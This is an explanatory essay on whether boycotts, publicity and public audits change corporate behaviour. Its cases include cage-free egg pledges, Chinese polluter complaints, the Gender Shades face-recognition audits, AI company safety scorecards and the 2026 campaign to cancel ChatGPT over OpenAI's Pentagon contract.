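Boycotts also harm companies in ways that sales figures and share prices don't show. *Blacklisted Benefactors* found that companies contributed less to election campaigns after a boycott, and that politicians refunded a larger share of those contributions. An executive who depends on allies in the legislature might care more about that than about a small fall in revenue.

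McDonnell, King and Soule, in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. Those that activists challenged repeatedly tended to set up a board committee on social responsibility or publish reports on the subject. These measures were defensive, but the companies then became more receptive to shareholder proposals on social issues, perhaps without intending to. A committee makes some directors responsible for hearing complaints, while a published report gives outsiders claims they can check.

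This is a reason not to dismiss such committees as merely symbolic. It also means that the statistics can miss a boycott's later effects. A boycott that wins nothing within six months counts as a failure, even if it leads to a committee that accepts a different group's proposal five years later. But a company can be receptive to a proposal without carrying it out, and companies that were becoming more open for other reasons might have set up the committees and welcomed the proposals anyway.

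Researchers can measure what companies produce instead of relying on their announcements. *Friend or Foe* counted innovations related to climate change at 500 large American companies over 25 years and compared them with the activities of 136 environmental groups. It matched targeted companies with similar ones that activists had left alone. Confrontational campaigns led to more innovation than cooperation did, but cooperation was better at producing unusual innovations, possibly because the groups gave companies knowledge they lacked. Innovations are harder to fake than promises, although a company can develop a cleaner technology and barely use it.

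### Cage-free eggs

The campaign to free hens from cages is the best record of whether companies keep their promises. Most laying hens in large-scale farming used to live in wire cages too small to spread their wings in, and animal welfare groups asked food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. Between 2015 and 2018 the groups won pledges from almost all of the largest retailers, fast-food chains and catering companies in the United States and Europe. They then extended the campaign to other regions, and about 150 multinational companies made pledges covering their operations worldwide.

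In 2023 Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded many of the campaigns, estimated that companies had adopted about 3,000 new policies on farm animals in ten years. Almost 1,000 companies had gone cage-free as promised, or 88 percent of those whose deadline had passed by the end of 2022. That implies that more than 100 of about 1,100 companies had missed their deadline.

This is a high rate for voluntary promises, but the people who publish the count also run or pay for the campaigns. They have a reason to show donors success, though they also have a reason to expose companies that fall behind. Much of the evidence has to come from the companies, since outsiders cannot inspect every supplier, and a quarter of the world's largest food companies were not reporting their progress publicly.

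The 88 percent also leaves out pledges that had not yet come due. Many of the biggest American buyers had set deadlines of 2025, and companies that choose an early deadline are probably those that find the change easiest. The figure gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as a supermarket group that buys billions of eggs, so the share of companies that kept their pledges could be very different from the share of hens moved out of cages.

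Laws also contributed to the change. In 2018, California voters approved a ban on the sale of eggs from caged hens, and the state began to enforce it in 2022. Companies that sold eggs there had to switch to cage-free eggs whether or not they had made a pledge. The campaigns may still deserve some credit, because companies that have already promised to change have less reason to fight a law that makes their competitors do the same.

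The animal welfare groups kept monitoring companies after winning pledges. They employed permanent staff, backed by volunteers, who followed particular companies for years, and they asked for public progress reports so that missed deadlines would be visible. They also divided the work. Groups such as Compassion in World Farming advised companies on how to make the change, while groups such as The Humane League were prepared to organize petitions and protests against companies that refused, delayed or broke their pledges.

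Some companies made pledges without a fight. One campaigner recalls that The Humane League's British branch won about 50 commitments in its first year with a single employee, mostly by asking companies that nobody had asked before. A newspaper search for the word "boycott" would find neither these commitments nor the reason companies made them so easily, which was probably that the change cost them little.

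The demand was unusually well suited to this kind of campaign. Cage-free eggs cost perhaps 10 to 30 percent more than other eggs, but for most food companies they are one ingredient among many, so executives could work out the cost in advance and see that it had a limit. A company could find new suppliers within months. Existing standards also defined "cage-free", which made a broken promise hard to hide.

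Where no standard existed, campaigners sometimes asked companies to commit to one that would be set later. For example, they wanted companies to use slower-growing breeds of chicken but did not yet know which breeds suffered least, so they asked companies to commit to whatever breeds a named certifier approved after research at the University of Guelph in Canada. Campaigners who ask AI companies for outside audits have had a similar difficulty. Until somebody specifies who does the audit, which models it covers and what counts as failing, a company that promises an audit can satisfy the pledge with almost anything.

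## Experiments with publicity, and public audits of AI products

King found that 37 percent of boycotts succeeded, but had no comparison group of similar companies that weren't boycotted. Experiments with publicity do have a comparison group. If violations fall by 10 percent at the publicized companies and by 8 percent at the others, only the difference of 2 percentage points can be attributed to the publicity. This holds only if the two groups were alike to begin with, and the surest way to make them alike is to choose at random which companies are publicized. Where that is impossible, researchers look for a natural experiment, in which an accident or an arbitrary rule determines which companies get the publicity.

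### Polluters in China

The largest such experiment, reported in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024), covers 24,620 plants that produce more than three quarters of China's industrial emissions. Monitors at each plant post hourly readings online, so regulators and the public could already see every violation. A lottery decided how volunteers would respond when a plant broke its limits between May and December 2020. For five sevenths of the plants, they complained privately to the local regulator or the company. For one seventh, they posted much the same complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and tagged the regulator. They did not complain about the remaining seventh.

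On an average day, 0.94 percent of the plants in the comparison group broke a limit. Private complaints reduced that rate by 24 percent and public ones by 62 percent. Public complaints also cut the concentration of sulfur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12 percent, but private ones had no clear effect on it.

Fear of the regulator explains this better than fear of customers. Companies that made finished goods had more of a public image to protect, but they did not respond consistently more than others. In a second lottery, the researchers paid for about ten extra likes and shares on half of the Weibo posts. Regulators were then 40 percent more likely to reply and nearly 65 percent more likely to inspect the plant. Local officials told the researchers that they had to balance economic growth against the risk of unrest, which could end their careers.

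The concession also cost the companies little. The researchers went along on inspections and saw that almost all the large polluters already owned the equipment they needed and sometimes switched it off to save energy.

The gains do not seem to have come at the expense of enforcement at other plants. To check whether inspectors had neglected those plants to deal with the complaints, Buntaine and colleagues had volunteers cover 95 percent of plants in some cities and 70 percent in others. Plants that drew no complaints behaved no worse in the cities with more complaints.

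### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fines employers for dangerous conditions. Since 2009 its offices have generally issued a press release when a fine exceeds a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so the rule creates a natural experiment. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used it to study the fined workplaces and their neighbors.

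The main comparison covers 9,761 later inspections of workplaces in the same industry as the fined workplace and within 5 kilometers of it. Inspectors found about 2.3 violations per visit if the original fine was below the cutoff and 0.4 fewer if it was above. The offices did not follow their rule closely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented 0.4 ÷ 0.24, or about 1.7 violations per inspection, which is 73 percent of the usual number.

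That figure is widely quoted but imprecise. Given the margin of error in Johnson's appendix, the true fall in violations could be anywhere from about a fifth to 100 percent. The effect was smaller over a wider area, at about 30 percent within 50 kilometers. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), one press release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections.

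A regulator was also the source of this publicity, but employers seem to have worried more about how their workers would react. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero in areas where few workplaces had unions, and about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection in areas with more unions. Workers can probably use bad publicity as an argument with their employer when they have a union. Employers also reduced other kinds of violation by about as much as the kinds OSHA had just penalized nearby, so they were not merely guessing what inspectors would look for next.

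The evidence on the shamed workplaces themselves is weaker. They had fewer violations afterwards, but the difference was no longer significant once Johnson excluded inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents.

### Mine safety and Russian shareholders

Publicity can also work through investors. Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety records in those reports. Mine-safety inspectors already published the records on a website, but the law put them in front of investors. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that safety citations at the SEC filers' mines fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines, and that productivity fell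 by 0.9 percent.

Investors did react to the filings. When a company reported a safety citation in an SEC filing as well as on the website, the typical share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points more negative. After the most serious safety orders, mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much if the company had filed a report.

The covered mines were not chosen at random, however. Large listed owners may have had other reasons to improve after an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people that April. Regulators could still inspect and fine every mine, covered or not. Woody objected in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that a law meant to protect miners should not exempt companies merely because they do not file with the SEC.

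Alexander Dyck, Natalya Volchkova and Luigi Zingales studied Russian companies that cheated their shareholders between 1999 and 2002, when courts and regulators gave investors little protection. To separate the effect of media coverage from that of the abuse itself, they used the holdings of the Hermitage Fund, an investment fund. The fund lobbied journalists about companies it owned shares in, so those companies got more coverage for a reason that had little to do with how badly they had behaved.

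In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Zingales reports that one more article in the Financial Times or The Wall Street Journal raised by five percentage points the chance that a company would reverse an abuse. Hermitage may also have helped its companies' shareholders in other ways, such as lobbying officials, and the method would attribute some of that effect to the newspapers. Coverage worked only against conduct that broke widely accepted norms. Most people agree that managers should not steal from shareholders, but people disagree about whether a company should sell face recognition to the police or build more powerful AI models.

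### Gender Shades

The best-known public audit of AI products also has a comparison group, though a much weaker one. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classification software from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that makes Face++. This kind of software guesses from a photograph of a face whether the person is a man or a woman.

Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of light-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a standard six-point scale, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". The error rates in May 2017 were:

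| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

An average hides most of this. AI News reported that IBM's software was right about 88 percent of the time across all the portraits. In an older US government benchmark, only 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women and 59 percent were lighter-skinned men. With that mix, the same error rates for each group would average about 5 percent instead of 12.

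On 19 December 2017, before naming the companies publicly, the auditors sent each one the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

### The second test

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that Gender Shades had not named, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

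| | Named in 2018 | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The named companies improved by far more than chance could explain on a benchmark with about 270 darker-skinned women. But this doesn't establish that naming a company makes it fix its product. There are only five companies, and nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, performed in 2017. They could have improved just as much from a worse start.

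Amazon and Kairos are unlikely to have improved as much as the named companies, whose error rates for darker-skinned women fell by an average of 22 points. To match that drop, Amazon's software would have had to misclassify about 54 percent of darker-skinned women in 2017, which is worse than random guessing. Kairos would have needed an error rate of 45 percent, well above that of any company in the first test.

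Ordinary technical progress could still explain part of the improvement if some companies updated their software earlier than others. IBM's results look partly like a general upgrade, since its error rate fell by 95 percent for darker-skinned men, by two thirds for lighter-skinned women and by only half for darker-skinned women, the group featured in the headlines.

Amazon and Kairos, the comparison group, were also exposed to the publicity. Gender Shades was widely reported, and Kairos's chief executive discussed it publicly. If the publicity pushed companies that the audit had not named to improve, the comparison understates its effect. All three companies that the audit did name received both a private warning and bad press, so nobody can tell which mattered more. IBM must have begun work before the press coverage, because it already had results from its new version when the audit became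 public.

Companies can also raise their score on a test without improving their products much. The Gender Shades paper offered its benchmark for download, although the auditors later wrote that no company had received it before the second test. Keeping it private would have offered limited protection, since the portraits came from the public websites of six known parliaments. IBM assembled a similar collection and reported an error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women. The auditors found a rate of 17 percent on their own benchmark, which is a good reason not to rely on companies' tests of their own products.

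### New photographs and new tasks

Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested whether the improvements held up on other pictures. In October 2019 they ran 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities through software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered. These are the gaps in accuracy between the best and worst of the four groups:

| | Man or woman | Age | Smiling or not |
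|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points | 8.0 points |
| Amazon | 0.50 points | 29.1 points | 9.8 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points | 3.0 points |

The improvement in gender classification extended beyond parliamentarians. Microsoft's software made one mistake in 1,600 photographs of celebrities. However, celebrities are an easy test because photographs of them are widely available online and may have been in the training data.

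The companies still had large gaps on tasks that nobody had audited. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only what the audits measure. The age results fit that explanation, but estimating age is also a harder task, and all three companies were bad at it. Clarifai, which had never been audited, had a smaller gap on age than the two audited companies. The employers in Johnson's study, by contrast, corrected all kinds of violation, perhaps because workers with a union can complain about any hazard they notice, whereas an AI audit covers only the task its auditors chose.

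Even a fairer version of the product may not be desirable. Raji and colleagues point out that gender classification can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as intended. Microsoft came to a similar view of some of its own features. In 2022 it announced that it would stop offering software that guesses a person's gender, age or emotional state from a face. This included the gender classification feature it had greatly improved after Gender Shades.

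### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the second audit when it appeared in January 2019. Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud division, argued that guessing a person's gender is facial analysis, whereas the police use facial recognition, which compares one face with others to identify someone. The auditors had tested an old version of the product, Rekognition, although Amazon had released a major update in November 2018. Wood also said that the police should act only on matches with a confidence score of at least 99 percent, and that Amazon's own test at that setting, against a million faces, had produced no false matches.

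Buolamwini replied that both kinds of software learn from photographs of faces, so bias in one is a reason to check the other. The auditors had tested the version that customers were using in August 2018. Customers did not have to use the 99 percent setting, and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it used no such threshold. In the spring, dozens of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter that defended the audit and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police.

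Amazon was right that an error rate for classifying gender does not measure how often the software would identify the wrong suspect. But the concern behind the audit was justified. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, published tests of 189 facial recognition algorithms. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and East Asian faces as for white ones, though the best showed much smaller differences. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition for testing.

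Amazon's November 2018 update complicates the case for naming companies, because it came two months before the audit named Amazon in public. Amazon's gap in gender classification had nearly vanished by October 2019, but the update may already have closed it. If so, Amazon may have been reacting to Gender Shades, to civil liberties groups or to its own testing.

### Police use since June 2020

The audits put pressure on companies to make their software more accurate, but many campaigners wanted companies to stop selling it to the police altogether. Greater accuracy might even make the police more eager to buy it.

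Three companies met part of that demand within four days. On 8 June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. On 10 June Amazon announced it would bar the police from using Rekognition for a year. A day later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company did not sell face recognition to American police departments and would not do so until Congress passed a law on it.

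The audits alone cannot explain the timing, since the second had come out more than a year earlier. On 25 May a police officer in Minneapolis had murdered George Floyd, and millions of people were protesting against police violence. The research probably still mattered. Buolamwini had testified before Congress in 2019, listing both audits and their press coverage in her written statement (Buolamwini (2019)), and campaigners had publicized the issue for two years. When the protests made companies want to show that they were responding, face recognition was an obvious thing to give up.

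The companies also had little revenue to lose by giving it up. IBM reportedly earned little from the technology, Microsoft said it had no police customers, and the Oregon sheriff's office had been paying Amazon less than $10 a month. The theory of concession costs would predict that companies make such promises quickly and keep them.

On the whole they have lasted. None of the three appears to have formally withdrawn its promise by 2026, but each promise is narrower than the headlines suggested:

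| | What the company has kept to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Sells no general-purpose face recognition | Custom work for governments. In 2023 it won a contract of about £55 million to build a biometric system for the British Home Office that includes face matching. |
| Amazon | Extended its one-year pause in 2021 "until further notice" | Uses other than matching faces in police investigations, such as searches for missing people. In 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. |
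| Microsoft | Wrote the ban into the terms of its face recognition service, and in 2024 into those of its OpenAI service | Most sales to police forces abroad. The ban on using live face recognition on officers' mobile cameras does apply worldwide. |

IBM said the British contract was consistent with its promise because the system would not be used for mass surveillance. In December 2025, Amazon's subsidiary Ring also introduced a face recognition feature for its doorbell cameras that recognizes regular visitors.

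The three large companies kept their promises fairly well, but the police continued to use face recognition from other suppliers. Specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI made no similar promises, and in 2023 Clearview's chief executive said that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software. These companies depend on government customers and sell little to the public, so a campaign that embarrassed Amazon put much less pressure on them. Microsoft said it was waiting for rules from Congress, which had still not passed a law five years later.

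### Scorecards of frontier AI companies

Since 2023, several organizations have published scorecards of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Most of these scorecards grade a company's policies and published documents instead of testing its products.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. These are the overall grades, with the scores behind them, for the six companies that appeared in all of the first three editions of its AI Safety Index:

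| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |
| Zhipu AI (later Z.ai) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) |

The average rose from 1.25 to 1.74, or about half a grade, but the rise is hard to interpret because the criteria and the panel changed between editions. Zhipu's score nearly halved in seven months and nearly doubled in the next five, and its safety practices probably didn't change that much. If the grading can move a score by half a point, most of the changes in the table could be noise, though OpenAI's gain of a full point is less likely to be.

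Some of the companies did publish more. Meta and xAI had no safety framework when the first edition appeared, and both released one in February 2025, though xAI's was a draft. Their grades were probably not the reason, since both had promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, held in February 2025. By the third edition, a European code of practice and a new California law also called on large developers to publish their safety policies. There is no comparison group, because every leading developer faces the same laws and almost every one gets a grade.

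SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, had less encouraging results. Between October 2024 and July 2025, xAI's rating rose from zero after it published its draft, but the ratings of Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell, and SaferAI rated no company better than "weak". Both organizations give companies credit mainly for what they have written down. In the two 2025 editions of the AI Safety Index, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as humans. Companies seem readier to publish a document, which is far easier, than to solve that problem or slow down until somebody does.

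The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides the clearest evidence that a scorecard can change what companies do. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score what developers disclose about their models. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. For the second edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and each developer disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 of the 100 questions. Those disclosures came directly from the scoring process, though companies that agree to submit a report are probably more cooperative than others.

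The average had dropped to about 40 by the third edition, in December 2025. The researchers had made some of the questions harder and added new companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Still, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM scored 95. Some companies are evidently willing to accept a low score. The face-recognition audits used the same photographs and scoring each year, and a company could raise its score by fixing one feature, whereas a scorecard of whole companies needs new questions as the technology changes.

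## Customers who leave: boycotts, cancellations and user revolts

A company can tolerate a low scorecard grade as long as its customers keep buying. A boycott seems the most direct way to raise a company's disruption cost, because customers can leave without anyone's permission, but far more people support a boycott than carry it out. Sharing a post is easier than changing a habit, and each customer knows that the company won't notice one lost sale. Some of the people who promise to stop buying a product never bought it.

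Purchase data can show whether customers follow through on boycott pledges. Market research firms recruit panels of households that submit their receipts, so researchers can see whether people who bought a brand before a controversy still buy it afterwards. The receipts can also reveal a "buycott", in which other people buy more to support the company. A count of pledges would miss these purchases.

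### Goya, 2020

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin food brand, praised President Donald Trump. Trump's opponents called for a boycott, and his supporters responded with a buycott, a campaign to buy Goya's products. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) compared the two using household purchase data. Most of the social media posts and press coverage were about the boycott, yet Goya's sales rose by 22 percent.

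The rise in Goya's sales disappeared within three weeks. Even a 22 percent increase throughout that period would have added only about 1.3 percent to annual sales. In heavily Republican counties sales rose by 56.4 percent, but the new buyers did not keep buying. SciTechDaily reported that a modest boycott effect lasted up to eight weeks in heavily Democratic counties. Latino households, Goya's core customers, did not significantly reduce their purchases, although they tend to vote Democratic. Anyone judging by social media would have expected sales to fall.

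### Bud Light, 2023

On 1 April 2023 Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, posted a sponsored video for Bud Light on Instagram, and conservatives called for a boycott. In the week the video appeared, Bud Light's sales were 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier. Two weeks later they were 17 percent lower, according to MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023), which noted that such boycotts are often short-lived.

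The Bud Light boycott had a lasting effect on sales. Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2024) found in *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* that sales fell by 28 percent over the first three months. About a year after the video, SAN reported that four weeks of sales were 27.1 percent lower than in the same weeks of 2023. The boycott had probably already reduced the 2023 sales, so the drop from the original level was even larger. By July 2024 Bud Light, once the best-selling beer in the United States, had fallen to third place. Its brewer, AB InBev, did not lose all of those sales, because it also makes Michelob Ultra, which had risen to second.

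A survey would also have been a poor guide in the case of Bud Light. Fortune (2023) reported that a Deutsche Bank survey in August 2023 found that 19 percent of beer drinkers were no longer willing to buy the brand, down from 21 percent in July. The bank predicted that sales would recover in the coming months.

Bud Light drinkers could easily switch to Coors Light or Miller Lite, which are similar beers and usually on the same shelf. A household that cooks with Goya's beans and seasonings every week probably gives up more by changing brands. Many of Goya's critics also seem to have bought little from it, whereas Bud Light had a great many conservative customers. Bud Light's drinkers were much more politically divided than those of Modelo, Corona or Heineken, according to Brauwelt, a brewing trade magazine.

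No buycott made up for Bud Light's lost sales either. AB InBev distanced itself from the promotion in May, which gave Mulvaney's supporters little reason to buy the beer and did not win back the people who had left. Sales at first fell more in Republican counties, but the gap narrowed as sales in Democratic counties kept falling. An article in the Harvard Business Review attributes this to shops and distributors giving Bud Light less space. Less space could reduce sales even among people who had no opinion about the video.

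Two cases are too few to establish which of these differences mattered most, but they show that a boycott can cost a company a lot without winning the boycotters much. AB InBev's boycotters never agreed on a demand, so no concession by the company would reliably have ended the boycott.

### Advertisers and Facebook, 2020

Facebook's paying customers are its advertisers. In June 2020, civil rights groups including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP started a campaign called Stop Hate for Profit, which asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July. More than 1,000 companies, including Unilever, Coca-Cola and Starbucks, joined or announced their own pauses.

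Unlike most pledges, the advertisers' pledges to pause came from real customers and were easy to check. But Facebook had more than nine million advertisers, and the 100 largest brought in only 16 percent of its revenue. It sells advertising space by auction, so when a large brand stops bidding, the price falls a little and someone else buys the space. Facebook said its advertising revenue grew roughly 10 percent in the first three weeks of July, about as fast as in the previous quarter. Revenue for July to September was 22 percent higher than a year before. Some advertisers had also been cutting their budgets because of the pandemic, so Facebook may have lost little extra revenue when they paused.

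Facebook's shares fell 8.3 percent on 26 June, when Unilever announced its advertising pause, taking about $56 billion off the company's value. The S&P 500 fell 2.4 percent that day, so perhaps 6 percentage points of the drop were specific to Facebook. That is a large abnormal return, but the shares recovered within about a week.

Facebook did change some rules. On the day of the fall, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would ban advertisements that describe ethnic groups or immigrants as a threat, and would label rule-breaking posts that it left up as newsworthy. Facebook also agreed to appoint a senior civil rights executive, one of the campaign's ten demands, and filled the post in January 2021. After meeting Zuckerberg in July 2020, the organizers said that Facebook had not committed to most of their demands. In October 2020 it banned Holocaust denial.

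The boycott was one of several pressures behind these changes. Facebook had also been under a civil rights audit since 2018, and an election was approaching. Some of the changes did not last, as Meta, Facebook's parent company, loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025.

### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

Chatbot users can switch more easily than Facebook's advertisers could, since several companies sell similar products at similar prices. The first large boycott of an AI company began over political donations. QuitGPT, a loose coalition of activists, formed after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political committee supporting Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported that 17,000 people had signed pledges on the campaign's website.

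On Friday 27 February 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement for classified use of its models with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its Claude models without limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had moved to shut it out of government work. By the following Monday, QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, and it later claimed 2.5 million. The higher figure doesn't show how many people had left, because it combines those who had cancelled with those who had pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

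App data are better evidence. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, Americans removed the ChatGPT app from their phones almost four times as often as on the day before. Other daily changes in the United States were smaller:

| Change from the previous day | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
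|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | Not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | Not given |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days. The app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, up from 124th a month before. On 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

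The effect on ChatGPT's use was much smaller than the headlines suggested. Part of the weekend fall probably happened because fewer people work or study on weekends. ChatGPT's daily American users were only 2 percent below their level of a week earlier. Lee also reports a 17 percent fall in visits to the website, but that figure compares a Sunday with a Monday.

Claude could grow very quickly without ChatGPT shrinking much. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so Claude could have doubled its audience by taking fewer than 2 percent of ChatGPT's users.

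Removing an app also doesn't cancel a subscription. Most ChatGPT users paid nothing, and a subscriber who deleted the app could still use the website. The surge in removals is good evidence that many people were angry enough to act, but weak evidence about OpenAI's revenue.

### What OpenAI changed in the contract

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes both the original terms and the revision. The first version, published on 28 February, allowed the department to use the models for "all lawful purposes". It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but left existing legal authorities to define the limits. Critics saw a gap, because the government can legally buy a great deal of personal data from commercial brokers, and AI makes it practical to search that data for information about particular people. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher,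 acknowledged that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered".

On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced three changes:

- The department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.
- The ban would cover tracking people with personal data bought from companies.
- Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

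These terms were an improvement, especially the one on purchased data, but they cover only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Lawyers could argue about what the government may do with information on Americans that it collects while looking for something else. The revision did not change the weapons clause, which bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already requires human control. OpenAI argued that its models could not power such weapons anyway, because it would run them only in the cloud, not on the weapons.

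OpenAI said the revision was meant to make its principles "as clear as possible" and that the department had shared them all along. In a memo to employees that he then posted publicly, chief executive Sam Altman wrote, "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. OpenAI said it had signed the contract because the military needed strong models and because the company wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and AI companies.

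The revision came three days after the first agreement, so public anger almost certainly contributed to it. How much customers contributed is harder to estimate. OpenAI employees had also criticized the deal publicly, and the memo went to them first. The department also had to agree to the revision. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the deal had seemed to be in danger unless the two sides addressed concerns about surveillance. At that point they had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it.

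The costs fit the theory fairly well. According to press reports, the contract was worth $200 million. A ChatGPT subscription typically cost $20 a month, so losing about 830,000 subscribers would cost OpenAI as much in a year. Giving up the contract might also have antagonized a government that had just punished Anthropic. New wording was a much smaller concession and addressed the most common complaint, but it gave nothing to people who wanted OpenAI out of military work.

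Outsiders can't easily check whether the department keeps to the terms. OpenAI says its safety software and staff with security clearances will detect violations, and it could end the contract if the government broke it. Both safeguards depend on OpenAI being willing to act against a customer in secret. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that layers of secrecy would make it very hard to understand what AI does in war.

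### The return of GPT-4o

Seven months earlier, OpenAI's users had won a quicker and more complete victory in a dispute about the product itself. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT without warning, including GPT-4o, which many users liked for its warm, conversational manner. Some said they had lost a friend. Others complained that they had built their work around the old model, or that GPT-5 gave shorter and worse answers.

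Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and it returned within days. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued GPT-4o, and promised plenty of notice before any future removal. OpenAI also raised subscribers' usage limits for GPT-5 and soon adjusted the model to sound friendlier.

Many of these users threatened to cancel, but OpenAI never published how many did. Unusually, no competitor could sell them the product they wanted, GPT-4o, so they relied on complaining (Hirschman's "voice") rather than leaving ("exit"). OpenAI could also see from the complaints exactly what to fix, and could fix it by switching a model back on. Doing so used some computing power but didn't require giving up a contract or a line of business.

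The concession lasted six months. In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Those users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. It faced a much smaller group of annoyed customers than in August, so it had less to lose by refusing. Two weeks was also short notice for people who thought of the model as a companion.

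### How many subscribers left?

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o two weeks before the Pentagon agreement and had also begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Some people who cancelled that spring were therefore leaving for reasons unrelated to the military, and cancellation data alone cannot separate them from those who left over the agreement.

OpenAI's own figures are too coarse to show whether it lost or gained a million subscribers. It reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers on 27 February (PPC Land, 2026) and gave the same figure in its next funding announcement (Constellation Research, *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month*).

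If all 2.5 million QuitGPT supporters had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $50 million a month, or 2.5 percent of its revenue. The actual loss must be far lower, since many supporters had only shared a post or made a pledge.

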